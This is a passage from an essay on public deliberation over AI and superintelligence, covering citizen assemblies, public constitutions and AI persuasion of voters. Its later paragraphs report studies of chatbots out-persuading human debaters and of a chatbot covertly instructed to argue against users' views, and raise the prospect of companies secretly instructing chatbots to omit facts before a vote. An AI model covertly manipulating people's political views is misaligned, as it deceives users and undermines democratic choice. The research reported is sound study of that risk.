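None of these exercises asked whether anyone should build superintelligence. In the public constitution exercise, Anthropic and a nonprofit called the Collective Intelligence Project trained a model on principles supplied by participants. The model was less biased in some areas than one trained on Anthropic's own principles, and Landemore takes this as evidence that public input can improve a model. But when Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, a small internal team had written it with help from some outside experts and the model itself.

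The Odyssean Institute, which promotes public deliberation on large risks, criticizes both companies for taking the existence of their technology for granted. The grant recipients could only advise OpenAI, and the project had no connection to decisions about releasing models. The institute cites one principle in the public constitution, "AI should be controlled and have limits", as a sign that participants had too little explanation of their task. It might also mean some of them wanted to answer a larger question than the one they were given.

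Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, find that most public involvement in AI goes no further than informing or consulting people. They place this roughly halfway up a ladder devised by the planner Sherry Arnstein, which runs from manipulating citizens at the bottom to giving them control at the top.

Taiwan's assembly had more influence because the government that convened it had the power to solve the problem it was discussing. Tang says officials texted 200,000 random numbers to ask what to do about the adverts, then chose 447 people who, as a group, matched the population. They sat at tables of ten, and each person had to persuade the other nine before an idea could go forward. That summer, Taiwan passed an anti-fraud law requiring online platforms to verify their advertisers.

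In 2026 campaigners tried to bring assemblies into international talks. The Citizens' Track on AI is campaigning for community assemblies and a worldwide deliberation to feed into the United Nations' Global Dialogue, and published recommendations for the next session in July. By September its organizers were still designing the local assemblies. They want people to discuss how AI affects their communities, a topic that could include superintelligence but doesn't have to.

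Open questions might not bring up the subject either. *World citizen assembly about AI announcement* predicts that AI safety wouldn't come up by default in most assemblies outside a few countries. It compares this to holding a world assembly on climate in the early 1970s. Members might have concentrated on air pollution and called global warming a problem for later, and governments could have quoted them for decades. Organizers who want a verdict on extinction risk therefore have to put it on the agenda themselves, and critics will accuse them of steering the discussion. The Cambridge council faced the same choice and gave its board the question directly.

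Summaries written by AI would add another kind of steering. Landemore cites an Economist investigation that found that many leading models express more extreme values than the average person in the 88 countries of a major survey. In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) argue that any method of combining people's views involves design choices that affect what the public appears to want. They would use AI summaries to help people understand one another but not to make binding decisions. That limit seems right for a decision about extinction, where AI could help draft the question but people should count the answers.

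### Who would persuade the voters

The Swiss drug companies campaigned in 1998 because they stood to lose a great deal if the ban passed. AI companies would have at least as much at stake in a vote on superintelligence, and many voters would ask those companies' chatbots for advice. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, the political scientist David Altman (2026) reports that political groups already use AI to draft ballot initiatives, gather signatures and persuade voters.

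Chatbots can be very persuasive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people rate their agreement with a British policy, discuss it by text with a person or an AI system for about 14 minutes, and rate it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale compared with a conversation about something else, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who had opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group.

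The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. A debater typically took about a minute and a half to give a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. In another of their experiments, AI raised more than three times as much for charity as professional canvassers, so it can change what people do as well as what they say.

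A company might also try to influence voters without their noticing. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They had 3,160 registered voters in three American states use a custom chatbot for their own purposes. For some, the chatbot quietly argued against their opinion of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The researchers chose this topic partly because AI companies have shown interest in it. Other participants used an ordinary chatbot for the same eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

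| Method | Change in attitude, in standard deviations | Change in a hypothetical vote |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

The one-point change was too small to distinguish from no effect. The covert method failed mostly because the chatbot had too few chances to bring up basic income. Even after Velez and colleagues added economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot, 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw basic income mentioned. They conclude that a company would have to persuade people openly to have much effect, which regulators could detect more easily and customers might resent.

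That is reassuring about ordinary life but less so about a referendum on AI. During the campaign people would raise the subject themselves, so a chatbot would have chances to discuss it that it lacked in the experiment. If one voter in ten had a conversation as effective as the open one, and the effect lasted until polling day, the result would move by about two points. A shift of half a point would have reversed the Austrian vote. The AI companies' opponents could use AI too, but they would be renting it from those companies or relying on weaker models.

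A chatbot that changes a voter's mind with accurate facts isn't manipulating her, but she can fairly complain if the company secretly instructed it to leave out facts that hurt the company's case. Election officials could require companies to disclose such instructions and let outsiders test how their chatbots answer questions about the vote. Voters could also get help from people with no financial stake in the result. In several elections since 2010, panels of about 20 randomly chosen Oregon voters have spent days questioning both sides of a ballot measure and then written a page about it for the official voters' pamphlet.
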